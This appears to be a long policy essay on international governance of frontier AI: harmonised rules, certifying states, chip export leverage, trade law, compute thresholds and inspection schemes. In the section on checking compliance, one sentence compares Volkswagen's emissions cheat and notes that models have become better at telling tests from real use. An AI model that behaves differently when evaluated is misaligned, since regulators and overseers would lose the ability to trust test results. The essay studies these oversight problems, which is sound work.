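Suppose the EU made labs remove certain biology papers from their training data, and a lab expected $2 billion in profit from Europe. The lab would use the filtered model everywhere if that cost it $200 million in lost sales, while training a second model for Europe cost $1 billion. But if the EU only required a report, which cost $10 million to prepare for European officials and $30 million to adapt for every country, the lab would write it for Europe alone. And if the lab expected only $100 million in profit from Europe, it would leave rather than filter the data. In 2024,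 for example, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of the uncertain rules there.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the EU's AI rules will spread to other markets as its privacy law did. The privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and running a second, weaker system made little sense. One side argues that AI rules mostly change the documents around a model, so a provider can cheaply give European customers more documentation than it gives others. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market.

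Both arguments can be right, but about different rules. A rule on whether or how to train a model is hard to confine to one market, because the lab trains the model once and sells it everywhere. Such rules should therefore spread more easily than disclosure duties, if the regulating country's market is valuable enough to keep the lab from leaving.

Governments have copied the EU's AI Act less than its lawmakers hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru as an imitator and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which governments try different rules and learn from the results.

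The EU has also had trouble keeping to its own timetable. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that the EU had reasons for the delay beyond giving companies and regulators time to prepare. The American commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. When a large market places burdens on foreign labs, the labs' home government can retaliate.

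### Shared standards and shared approvals

Governments can harmonise their rules by adopting identical ones or by agreeing on a minimum standard. A minimum suits restraints better because it lets countries be stricter but not laxer. But the least willing government usually decides how strict the minimum is.

Countries that agree on a compute threshold also need a common method of counting compute, and probably a common way to settle borderline cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post by the law student Aryan Sharma, suggests that technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could write such methods. Sharma warns that technical standards are worse at capturing matters like fairness and fundamental rights. They are more promising for measuring FLOP or protecting weights.

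Sharma thinks perfect harmonisation is impossible because governments have different priorities, and recommends mutual recognition where their main requirements agree. Sharma suggests following the EU's system for personal data, in which the European Commission can decide that another country protects data adequately, and companies may then send data there without further safeguards. But that system has been unstable. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance laws. If a court did the same to an agreement on AI models, a country relying on it might suddenly have to withdraw a product that its hospitals and companies used every day.

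Mutual recognition would be hard to start for frontier AI because there are few approvals to recognise. The United States requires none before release, and a foreign regulator would learn little about cyberattack or biological weapons risks from China's tests of public chatbots.

Countries could begin by accepting each other's test results. British and American officials have already assessed a Chinese model's hacking ability together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Electrotechnical Commission gets countries to accept each other's tests of electrical goods. The bodies that test products review one another's work, and countries may not repeat the tests. A government might accept another country's test of a plug but insist on its own test of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

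Countries could also rely on private auditors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification by accredited third parties can give regulators confidence even when their laws differ. An accreditor checks the auditors, so a country that accepts a certificate from abroad has to trust the accreditor instead of the other country's government. This approach would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a lab has secured its model weights. It would work less well for deciding whether to allow a dangerous training run, which few governments would leave to a private company.

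The World Internet Conference's assessment of countries' AI governance covers recognition of foreign certificates, as well as joint investigations and rulings against foreign AI companies. These measures are related because a country has more reason to accept another country's approval if it can get that country's help when something goes wrong.

Mutual recognition makes every country depend on the weakest regulator in the group. If a country accepts approvals from ten others, a lab needs to convince only the most lenient of them.

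### Bodies that set standards for states

Three international bodies already deal with weak national regulators in other industries, mainly by setting standards for governments.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 members. Its council adopts minimum standards for things like pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance, with help from technical panels that draw on industry expertise. A government that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but national regulators act on its standards. The American aviation regulator can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country doesn't supervise them well enough, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

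The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does similar work for shipping. Governments adopt conventions there, and many technical amendments take effect on a set date without a new round of ratification, unless enough members object. Each country must make ships under its flag comply. Other countries can inspect those ships in port and detain unsafe ones.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty. Its members agree on 40 recommendations, which governments then write into national law. FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

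In aviation, shipping and banking, a government has to supervise its own companies properly or they lose business abroad. This is fairly easy to enforce because a plane must land somewhere and a bank needs to deal with other banks. It would probably be harder to enforce for AI, since a model can cross a border over an ordinary internet connection.

### Certifying countries instead of labs

Trager and colleagues would apply the same approach to frontier AI. Their plan, from August 2023, has six steps:

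1. Governments build regulators for AI and agree on minimum standards.
2. A group of them creates an International AI Organization (IAIO), which develops the standards further with national regulators and companies.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own labs.
4. The IAIO certifies a country if it has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them. It doesn't certify labs or models.
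5. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to them.
6. After a transition period, a country must apply these trade rules to keep its own certificate.

The national law could require three kinds of licence. A lab would need one for each model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training methods before training began. The lab would also need a licence for itself as a company, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Operators of data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and would have to account for their chips, refuse to serve unlicensed labs, and report customers who trained frontier models.

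MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above the same 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. Under the plan of Trager and colleagues, a lab could train above it if its regulator approved. A country's certificate shows other countries that it has a working licensing system, but doesn't guarantee that every model developed there is safe.

Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would be cheaper than building an expert agency. The home government would still impose any penalty.

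### Why the trade rule is a condition

International penalties often fail because they hurt the country that imposes them. If B stops buying from A, B loses the trade, while every country shares the benefit of the pressure on A. Each government would therefore rather let others impose the penalties. The sixth step is meant to reduce this free-rider problem.

Suppose A has no certificate. B's trade in AI products and chips is worth $8 billion a year with the United States, $2 billion with other certified countries, and $1 billion with A.

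| Situation | B applies the trade rules | B ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Certification doesn't require the trade rules | $10 billion | $11 billion |
| Certification requires them | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Certification requires them, but the United States has left | $2 billion | $9 billion |

In the first row, B gains $1 billion by continuing to trade with A. In the second, continuing would lose B its certificate and all its trade with certified countries, so it cuts A off. Nobody has to organise a punishment, and as Trager and colleagues point out, governments would need collective action to *avoid* enforcing the rules. FATF's recommendations similarly require countries to make their banks take extra care with the countries FATF lists.

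The third row shows how the departure of one large market could undo the arrangement. Once the United States has left, B can keep its certificate only by giving up its American trade, and it does better by leaving too. That makes a certificate less valuable to everyone else, so others may follow. In this example, B gains by staying only while certified countries account for more than half of its AI trade.

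Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets might set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to a weaker version, if it survived at all. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an agreement that caps training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Notice would slow a cascade, but it would not change the amounts in the table.

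The regime is hard to start for the same reason. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests beginning with a partial consensus, perhaps among just a few major players. But a group without the United States would have to refuse the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which few governments would do. A group with the United States but without China could work commercially, but it would be much less useful if the aim was to restrain every frontier lab.

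The import ban would also be hard to enforce. It covers goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which could be almost any product if engineers using a chatbot at the factory counts. Customs officers can't tell which model was used to design a car. A ban on selling access to the models themselves would be narrower but much easier to enforce.

### Chips for compliant countries

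*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using chips, rather than general trade, as leverage. It borrows from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports to countries that don't accept inspection.

Each country would first build its own system, which could eventually include approval before large training runs, audits of data centres and tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise these systems and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by improving its rules.

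| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | ICAO, IMO and FATF | IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| What the international body examines | National laws and regulators | National systems, and also labs and data centres |
| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products, and of chips | Loss of advanced chips |
| Who must take part | Countries with large markets, and chip suppliers | A few chip-producing countries |

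What the two bodies examine differs only in degree, as Belfield says, since the IAIO could also monitor companies at a government's request.

The chip rule needs fewer participants. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that matter. The rule would also affect few ordinary buyers, because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of even high-end chips. Countries can't easily stockpile these chips, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The recent delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest losing access to chips would hurt a lab.

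The drawbacks Belfield discusses include giving countries more reason to smuggle chips, develop their own, or find ways to train with less computing. Belfield thought smuggling was relatively limited, but Epoch AI's later estimate for China suggests this was too optimistic. A compliant country could also become a route for illegal resale, so Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording its owners.

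China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that export controls already deny China the best chips, and this agreement would offer a way to regain access, which could be valuable to Chinese labs. But Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage, and China would have little reason to trust an inspector its rivals controlled.

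The plan gives other countries little power over the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute. Taiwan could in theory stop manufacturing chips for American companies, but it depends on American support for its defence. Belfield's agreement could make importers such as the United Arab Emirates regulate their data centres, but it would restrain American labs only if Washington chose to regulate them first.

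### Whether trade law would allow it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from discriminating between one another's products or banning imports or exports, but they allow exceptions, including for protecting human life and essential security interests. Trager and colleagues rely on these two exceptions to conclude that the proposed controls are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. Their analysis assumes that existing trade agreements cover AI, which lawyers still debate.

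A country that relied on the exception for protecting human life would have to show that its restriction was necessary. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A ban on dangerous models from countries without any safety rules might meet this test. A ban on every product made with such a model would be harder to justify, because the importing country could usually inspect the product instead. Basing the restriction on international standards would help the defence, since the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages members to use them.

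A WTO dispute over shrimp is a close precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it had insisted on essentially the same rules as its own and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An IAIO would have a fairly good case if it applied one standard to everyone and let countries meet it in different ways, but a group of rich countries would not if it simply barred the others' models.

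The security exception is less certain to apply. It covers measures that a country considers necessary during an emergency in international relations, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A general fear of future AI might not qualify. Export controls on chips with military uses fit the exception better, which favours Belfield's plan.

Losing a WTO case might change little in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has tightened them since. Weak enforcement makes both plans easier to carry out, but it also leaves small countries with less protection if a powerful member misuses certification.

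### Secrets, control and military AI

An inspector who learns how a lab trains its models could pass the method to a rival. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by keeping the International AI Organization (IAIO) away from the most advanced labs and having it examine the national regulators who inspect them.

Secrecy could still make the rules hard to update. Suppose an American lab finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. The IAIO should then lower its compute threshold, but the US government might not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving its reasons, or brief a few trusted officials, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Other members would have to accept the stricter limit partly on trust, and they would have good reason to suspect that the country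 asking for it also wanted to hold back competitors.

Belfield's agency could gather better evidence than a review of A's laws, because its inspectors might eventually enter data centres. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest sites and perhaps to randomly chosen chips, and would use remote checks that don't reveal what a chip is computing. Even so, labs with valuable secrets would have to accept more scrutiny.

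**Rich countries would have most of the power.** Countries with frontier labs are very unlikely to join a body that can outvote them on their own industry. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues propose something similar for the IAIO, balanced by seats for countries without frontier labs. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could draw the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some states keep nuclear weapons but denies them to others. The proposed agency would therefore also help poorer countries get access to computing and skills.

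Recent negotiations give these countries some reason for suspicion. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none were African. A country could lose its chips for failing to meet a standard it had no part in writing.

**The IAIO would not cover military AI.** The exclusion applies to systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected arms control to take much longer, and thought the most serious risks would appear first in private companies. In 2022 the American government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American firms invested $47 billion. A model that a company built for general use would still need a licence if the army later bought it.

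But a certified government could train an unlicensed model in a military data centre and keep its certificate. Its rivals might suspect this even if it wasn't happening, and start military projects of their own. Belfield's chip controls could limit such projects in countries that import chips, since armies need the same chips as companies, but not in countries that produce them. The military exclusion matters less while companies build nearly all frontier models, but it would matter far more if a government nationalised its labs.

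## Checking that governments enforce their rules

A certificate for a country's AI rules means little unless someone has checked that the rules work. The checkers need to find out separately whether the state has passed the law, whether its regulator applies it, and whether the labs comply, because one doesn't guarantee the next.

In 2016 FATF, the body that sets rules against money laundering, gave the United States the lowest possible rating for finding out who really owns American companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

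Companies can also break laws that regulators enforce. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in Europe and America before sale, but in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of them had software that could recognise a test and cut emissions only while it lasted. AI regulators may face a similar problem, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

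Poor supervision doesn't prove that companies are misbehaving. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a "significant safety concern" means that a state isn't supervising aviation well enough, not necessarily that any of its airlines is unsafe. A careful lab might likewise follow rules that nobody enforces, but other countries would have little reason to count on that.

### How countries audit one another

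FATF says over 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It rates a country's laws and their results separately. Experts from other member countries read the laws and the government's own account of how well they work, then visit to interview officials, prosecutors and banks. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the country can comment on the draft report and meet the assessors, but that the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. All the members then meet to discuss the report.

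For the legal rating, the assessors grade a country on each of FATF's 40 recommendations. FinIntegrity lists four grades, from "compliant" (no shortcomings) to "non-compliant" (major shortcomings). The assessors then rate 11 practical outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low, according to MemberCheck's *FATF Mutual Evaluations*. A country could be rated "compliant" because the law lets its police seize criminals' money, and still be rated "low" because they hardly ever do.

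Poor results on several outcomes bring closer monitoring and may put the country on FATF's public "grey list". Studies have found that listed countries, most of them developing economies, usually improved their compliance within a reasonable time because their governments feared economic damage. Researchers disagree about whether listing causes such damage, but fear of it has changed many laws. The share of countries whose laws FATF judged satisfactory rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although many of them still struggled to act effectively.

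ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes figures that show the same gap in more detail. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, which contained 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares the average scores of 159 states over ten years.

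| Part of the safety system | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

ICAO divides a safety system into eight parts. Five of them set the system up: laws, regulations, agencies, staff and technical guidance. Over a decade of audits, scores for these five rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the other three (licensing, surveillance and resolving problems) rose by only 3.7. States therefore improved much more at setting up their safety systems than at using them. Trained inspectors do add real capacity, though, and better enforcement may follow later.

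Some states also get worse between audits. When ICAO audited countries again, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that the audits help, and on average they may. But an old certificate is poor evidence of how a state is doing now if scores fall in over two-fifths of repeat audits. The score is also an imperfect measure, because some of the questions had nothing to do with safety oversight, according to an expert group cited in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*.

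Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began in 1999, even though air traffic has grown. ICAO credits the audits along with better technology and other safety measures, so the trend can't show how much the audits contributed.

Countries have changed their behaviour most clearly when they stood to lose business. After ICAO found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their licences, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. ICAO (2025) lists Russia among six states with unresolved significant safety concerns at the end of 2024, but the finding probably did Russia little further harm because it had already lost access to most Western airspace over its invasion of Ukraine.

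Audits also depend on the audited state's cooperation. ICAO postponed ten safety activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024, and states asked it to postpone about 30% of its separate security audits. States also have some control over how much of their results is published. By 2008 every member had agreed to publish its results, but each could choose between a one-page chart and the full report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

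An audit of AI regulators could copy FATF's separate ratings. The assessors would ask how many inspectors understand model training, how often they visit labs, and whether the regulator has ever delayed a model. A regulator that has approved a hundred training runs in a row may be lax, or the labs may be careful, so the assessors would have to re-examine some approvals themselves. They would need to return often, perhaps every year, which is feasible because few countries host frontier labs. The penalty would be the weak point, because the United States and China depend less than any other country on foreign approval of their AI rules, whereas Thailand needed access to foreign airports.

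### What inspectors would check under MIRI's draft

Auditing a regulator gives only indirect evidence about the labs. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would also require checks on the machines and the people who use them.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility, and register its location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. Each country would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

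Officials would begin with the largest clusters and compare the owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. An appendix to the draft allows until the second year to register the smallest clusters, which suggests that Scher and colleagues don't expect everyone to meet the 120-day deadline.

Inspectors would monitor the chips in declared facilities using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators would declare their computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the results. If nobody could verify what a machine was doing, it would have to stay switched off.

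Monitoring chips alone wouldn't reveal whether someone was doing banned research. American and Chinese officials would therefore interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such interviews and tracking conceivable, though many of the staff would surely resent them. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families. Secrecy clauses in their contracts could not be used against them.

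A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it within 12 hours. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

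The other side could at least learn something from a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear inspections.

### Sixteen chips and two thresholds

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². A simple calculation shows how well the 16-chip rule protects each threshold. If 16 H100s average 40% of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they perform

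16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The time they need is then

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days.

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, two years for one and about a week for the other, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which makes them faster, and run at 50% of their top speed. On either estimate, the rule protects the ban fairly well, because few people would spend years on a run that newer methods would overtake before it finished. The rule hardly protects the approval requirement, since a small unmonitored cluster could pass 10²² FLOP within weeks. For runs just above that level, the agreement would depend mostly on honesty, sales records and whistleblowers.

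The draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in about six months. This gap is more worrying because the starting point could be a published model that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The same calculation for larger clusters shows what inspectors would have to find. The last column follows *How to Catch a GPU* and assumes that nobody is hiding the site.

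| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Much harder |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 79 years | Hardly, from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and there are many more small sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

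A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be much easier to verify than MIRI's. A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need most of a year or longer to exceed the cap, giving investigators time to find it. Under MIRI's limit, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the agreement in a month. Anyone who thinks models above 10²⁴ FLOP are already too dangerous has to accept much more intrusive checks, which governments might be less willing to tolerate.

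### When training needs less compute

Scher and colleagues cite a finding that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every eight months. If that continued, a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need

- 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, or about 20 months on 16 H100s
- 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, or between six and seven months
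- 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, or 67 days.

The agreement's technical body could lower the FLOP limits to match. Its director could lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, though the United States or China could then block a longer change. Lowering the 16-chip limit would be harder. To keep the original five-year barrier, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, so inspectors would eventually be looking for single chips. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

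Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The threefold rate comes from years in which thousands of people published their methods and tested them on ever larger clusters. It would probably be lower under a working halt. The models that sixteen chips could train in 2029 might also still be harmless, since Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low. The calculation shows how fast the margin could disappear but doesn't estimate when models would become dangerous.

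*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a related conclusion by comparing three tasks: supervising known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. As the dangerous amount of compute falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first. The other two tasks stay workable for longer because supervising a known chip gets no harder as that amount falls, and all new AI chips still come from a few factories. The study considers only technical feasibility, so political and legal obstacles might stop inspectors much earlier.

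### Research on checking known chips

Inspectors in a declared data centre still have to work out what thousands of chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each source could in principle be enough alone to verify compliance, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

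Governments could use the human sources fairly soon, but they can't tell in advance how well these sources would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical sources could eventually give firmer evidence, but as of July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought states could probably evade them until engineers made substantial progress.

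Inspectors can look for undeclared training runs by using power meters to estimate how much computing a site did in a month, then subtracting the jobs the operator declared. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ operations in a month at 40% of top speed. One per cent of that is 10²⁴, which is MIRI's limit for a training run. Even an estimate with an error of only a few per cent would therefore be too imprecise to detect a run just over the limit, unless inspectors had other evidence.

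Recording the data that enters and leaves a site could be more exact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes a system that makes a time-stamped "hash" of all this traffic, a short code calculated from the data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the code again, but working back from the code to the data is practically impossible. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared jobs match the recorded codes. The method doesn't address undeclared data centres.

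Some checks could start sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive. Checking shipping documents puts little burden on the company but is weak, because documents can be false.

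The most promising of Avellar and Grunewald's cheaper methods measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. This can confirm which country a chip is in once it is installed and switched on, but not what it is computing. They would use it as a first check and send inspectors if something looked wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that governments could use inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

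Checking for forbidden training is easier than checking how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could allow a data centre to run existing models but fit it with slow cables. Slow cables wouldn't stop the data centre from using those models for banned AI research, and this gap matters more now than when they wrote the draft.

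### A government's own secret project

A government that hides a project from the world will hide it from auditors too, and its regulator may not know about it. Before 1991 international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. Governments responded with a new protocol that gave inspectors wider access and more information about undeclared activities.

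Sales records put a rough upper limit on how many AI chips a state could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. These are probably not all in one secret data centre, but about a thousand of them would be enough to break MIRI's limit in a month. The study can't rule out a state actively hiding a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

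MIRI's draft adds to the problem by making some allowance for military secrecy. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Armies would probably refuse to join without this exception, but a secret project would most likely be in one of these facilities.

People may be the best source in these cases. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. His case is encouraging for whistleblower schemes, but he defected 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

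### A regulator that depends on its national champion

Even an honest regulator may not want to find anything wrong with its country's most important company. When journalists reported suspected fraud at Wirecard, a celebrated German payments company, the country's financial regulator banned investors from betting against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist.

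An AI regulator could easily end up in a similar position. It would need the lab's engineers to explain the model, would struggle to match the lab's salaries, and would answer to ministers who wanted the lab to win. Even without such pressure, it might lack the means to check for itself. Avellar and Grunewald find that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American chip controls, has too little money and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not be enough, and recommend leaving much of the checking to exporters and accredited private auditors. American guidance forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding awkward facts about a customer, but a company that profits from the sale has little reason to look for them.

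Foreign regulators can provide a second opinion. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019. The American regulator, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, did the same two days later. MIRI's draft goes further by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10²² FLOP, so a lab's influence over its own government wouldn't be enough to get a run approved. But each country could also hold up the other's harmless projects for commercial reasons.

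### Inspections that expose trade secrets

MIRI's draft includes rules meant to stop inspectors from carrying a lab's methods to a rival. Inspectors could read the lab's training code and data on site but could not remove data or storage devices. An inspected country could reject individual members of a challenge inspection team. These rules protect files better than ideas, because a good engineer can remember how a method works.

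The draft reduces the risk of foreign inspectors learning secrets from new training, because monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, few of which would be secret. The risk is greater at data centres that run existing frontier models, because inspectors would be close to the weights and customers' data. Power meters and traffic recorders could partly reduce it by letting inspectors check a data centre without entering it, if both countries had examined the devices and trusted them not to leak information. A 1987 missile treaty used a similar approach, allowing American and Soviet inspectors to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain factories without entering the factories themselves.

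Governments also have to decide who sees the results. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would share everything it learned with both the United States and China. Under a parallel treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, which has the same FLOP limits, the international body would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Labs would probably prefer the second arrangement. But each government would then have to trust the body's word that its rival was complying, and Scher and colleagues expect neither the United States nor China to do so.

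## Whether a lab could relocate

A lab that faced strict limits and regular inspections at home might look for a more lenient country. Legislators who propose AI rules often hear this warning, sometimes from the labs themselves. But to escape a state's rules, a lab would have to relocate, meaning move itself, or enough of its staff, chips, model weights and money, out of that state's reach. Most of the moves companies talk about would leave the lab within that state's reach.

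### Four kinds of move

| Move | What goes abroad | What the home state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The registration and perhaps some executives | Almost everything, since staff, machines and money are still on its territory |
| Next data centre | New chips, and copies of the weights | Give orders to the company and its engineers, and limit the supply of chips |
| Individual staff | What they know | Regulate the lab as before, and restrict some work its citizens do abroad |
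| Whole lab | Staff, chips, weights and money | Close its market to the lab, and press foreign banks and suppliers to cut it off |

Moving only its headquarters would change a lab's legal obligations least. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 but kept its factory in Fremont, and a California agency sued it the next year over the treatment of Black workers there. A lab that registered in Singapore but kept its engineers in San Francisco would still have to obey American law. A legislature can also continue to treat a company as domestic after it registers abroad. Since 2004, American tax law has done this if the company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, unless the company does substantial business in the new country. Congress could put a similar clause in a law on frontier labs.

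A company that builds a data centre overseas remains under its home state's authority. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a large site in Abu Dhabi, with the support of the American and Emirati governments. The site would help if OpenAI later wanted to leave the United States, because part of its computing power would already be abroad.

When individual researchers leave, the lab stays, but they may start a competitor. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, France's best-known AI lab, in 2023. One person's knowledge can occasionally matter a great deal. The United States held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme. A government can also regulate what its citizens do for foreign employers. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a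 licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days some of the companies involved told their American staff to stop work.

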